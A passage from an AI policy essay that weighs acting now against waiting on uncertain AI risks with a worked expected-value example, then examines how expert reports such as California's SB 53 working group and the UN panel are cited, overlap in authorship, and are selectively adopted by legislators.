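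Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models, which tobacco companies did not. Others said the historical cases were mostly policy successes. That objection is important because successes alone can't show how often early rules fail. Climate scientists also had decades of measurements, while experts still disagree about whether some AI risks are months or decades away.

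A simple calculation helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause $100 billion of damage, and a rule costing $1 billion would prevent half of it. Acting now has an expected net benefit of

0.05 × $50 billion − $1 billion = $1.5 billion

Now suppose that by waiting a year the government would learn for certain whether the danger was real, and would pay for the rule only if it was. If w is the chance that the rule would then come too late, waiting is worth

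0.05 × (1 − w) × ($50 billion − $1 billion) = $2.45 billion × (1 − w)

Waiting is better if w is below about 39 per cent, or below about 4 per cent if the rule costs only $100 million. The numbers are invented, and the example makes waiting look better than it is because a year's research would rarely settle the question. But the example shows that great uncertainty about a risk isn't by itself a reason to act or to wait, and that the cost of the rule and the chance of being too late matter more.

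This supports the working group's preference for cheap rules that produce evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting. SB 53 consists mostly of such rules. But incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, so governments would still have to rely on tests and forecasts for irreversible harms.

### When advisers become advocates

An expert who campaigns for a policy may start to select evidence that supports it, and opponents may then dismiss even the sound findings. Banning policy recommendations in a report is meant to prevent this, but the ban doesn't cover what people say about the report. At the launch of the UN panel's report, Secretary-General Guterres told governments "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). In a press release, another senior official described the report's statements on inequality as "independently verified" (United Nations, 2026). The panel reviews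 existing research, however, and a review can repeat errors in the studies it relies on.

Policymakers may also think they have more independent support than they do. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and reviewed the California draft. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the California report's lead writers, also helped write the 2026 international report. The California report takes its account of AI's risks largely from the first international report. A minister who cites all three reports may therefore be counting some of the same judgements three times.

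Disclosure helps here, as it does with evaluators. The UN requires disclosure from panel members and asks donors, who may include companies, for permission to publish their contributions. The Federation of American Scientists proposes publishing the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to frontier models, so that outsiders can check the government's choices. The California working group published its draft, summarised the criticisms and explained its changes, but it didn't say who made each comment, so readers can't see what the AI companies asked for.

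Politicians can still quote only the advice they like. California's legislators cited the working group in support of SB 53 but deleted "third-party evaluations", one of its main recommendations. They may have had good reasons, since business groups were arguing that AI auditing was too immature to require. A legislature that commissions or cites an expert report could publish a table of the recommendations it adopted, changed and rejected, with a reason for each.
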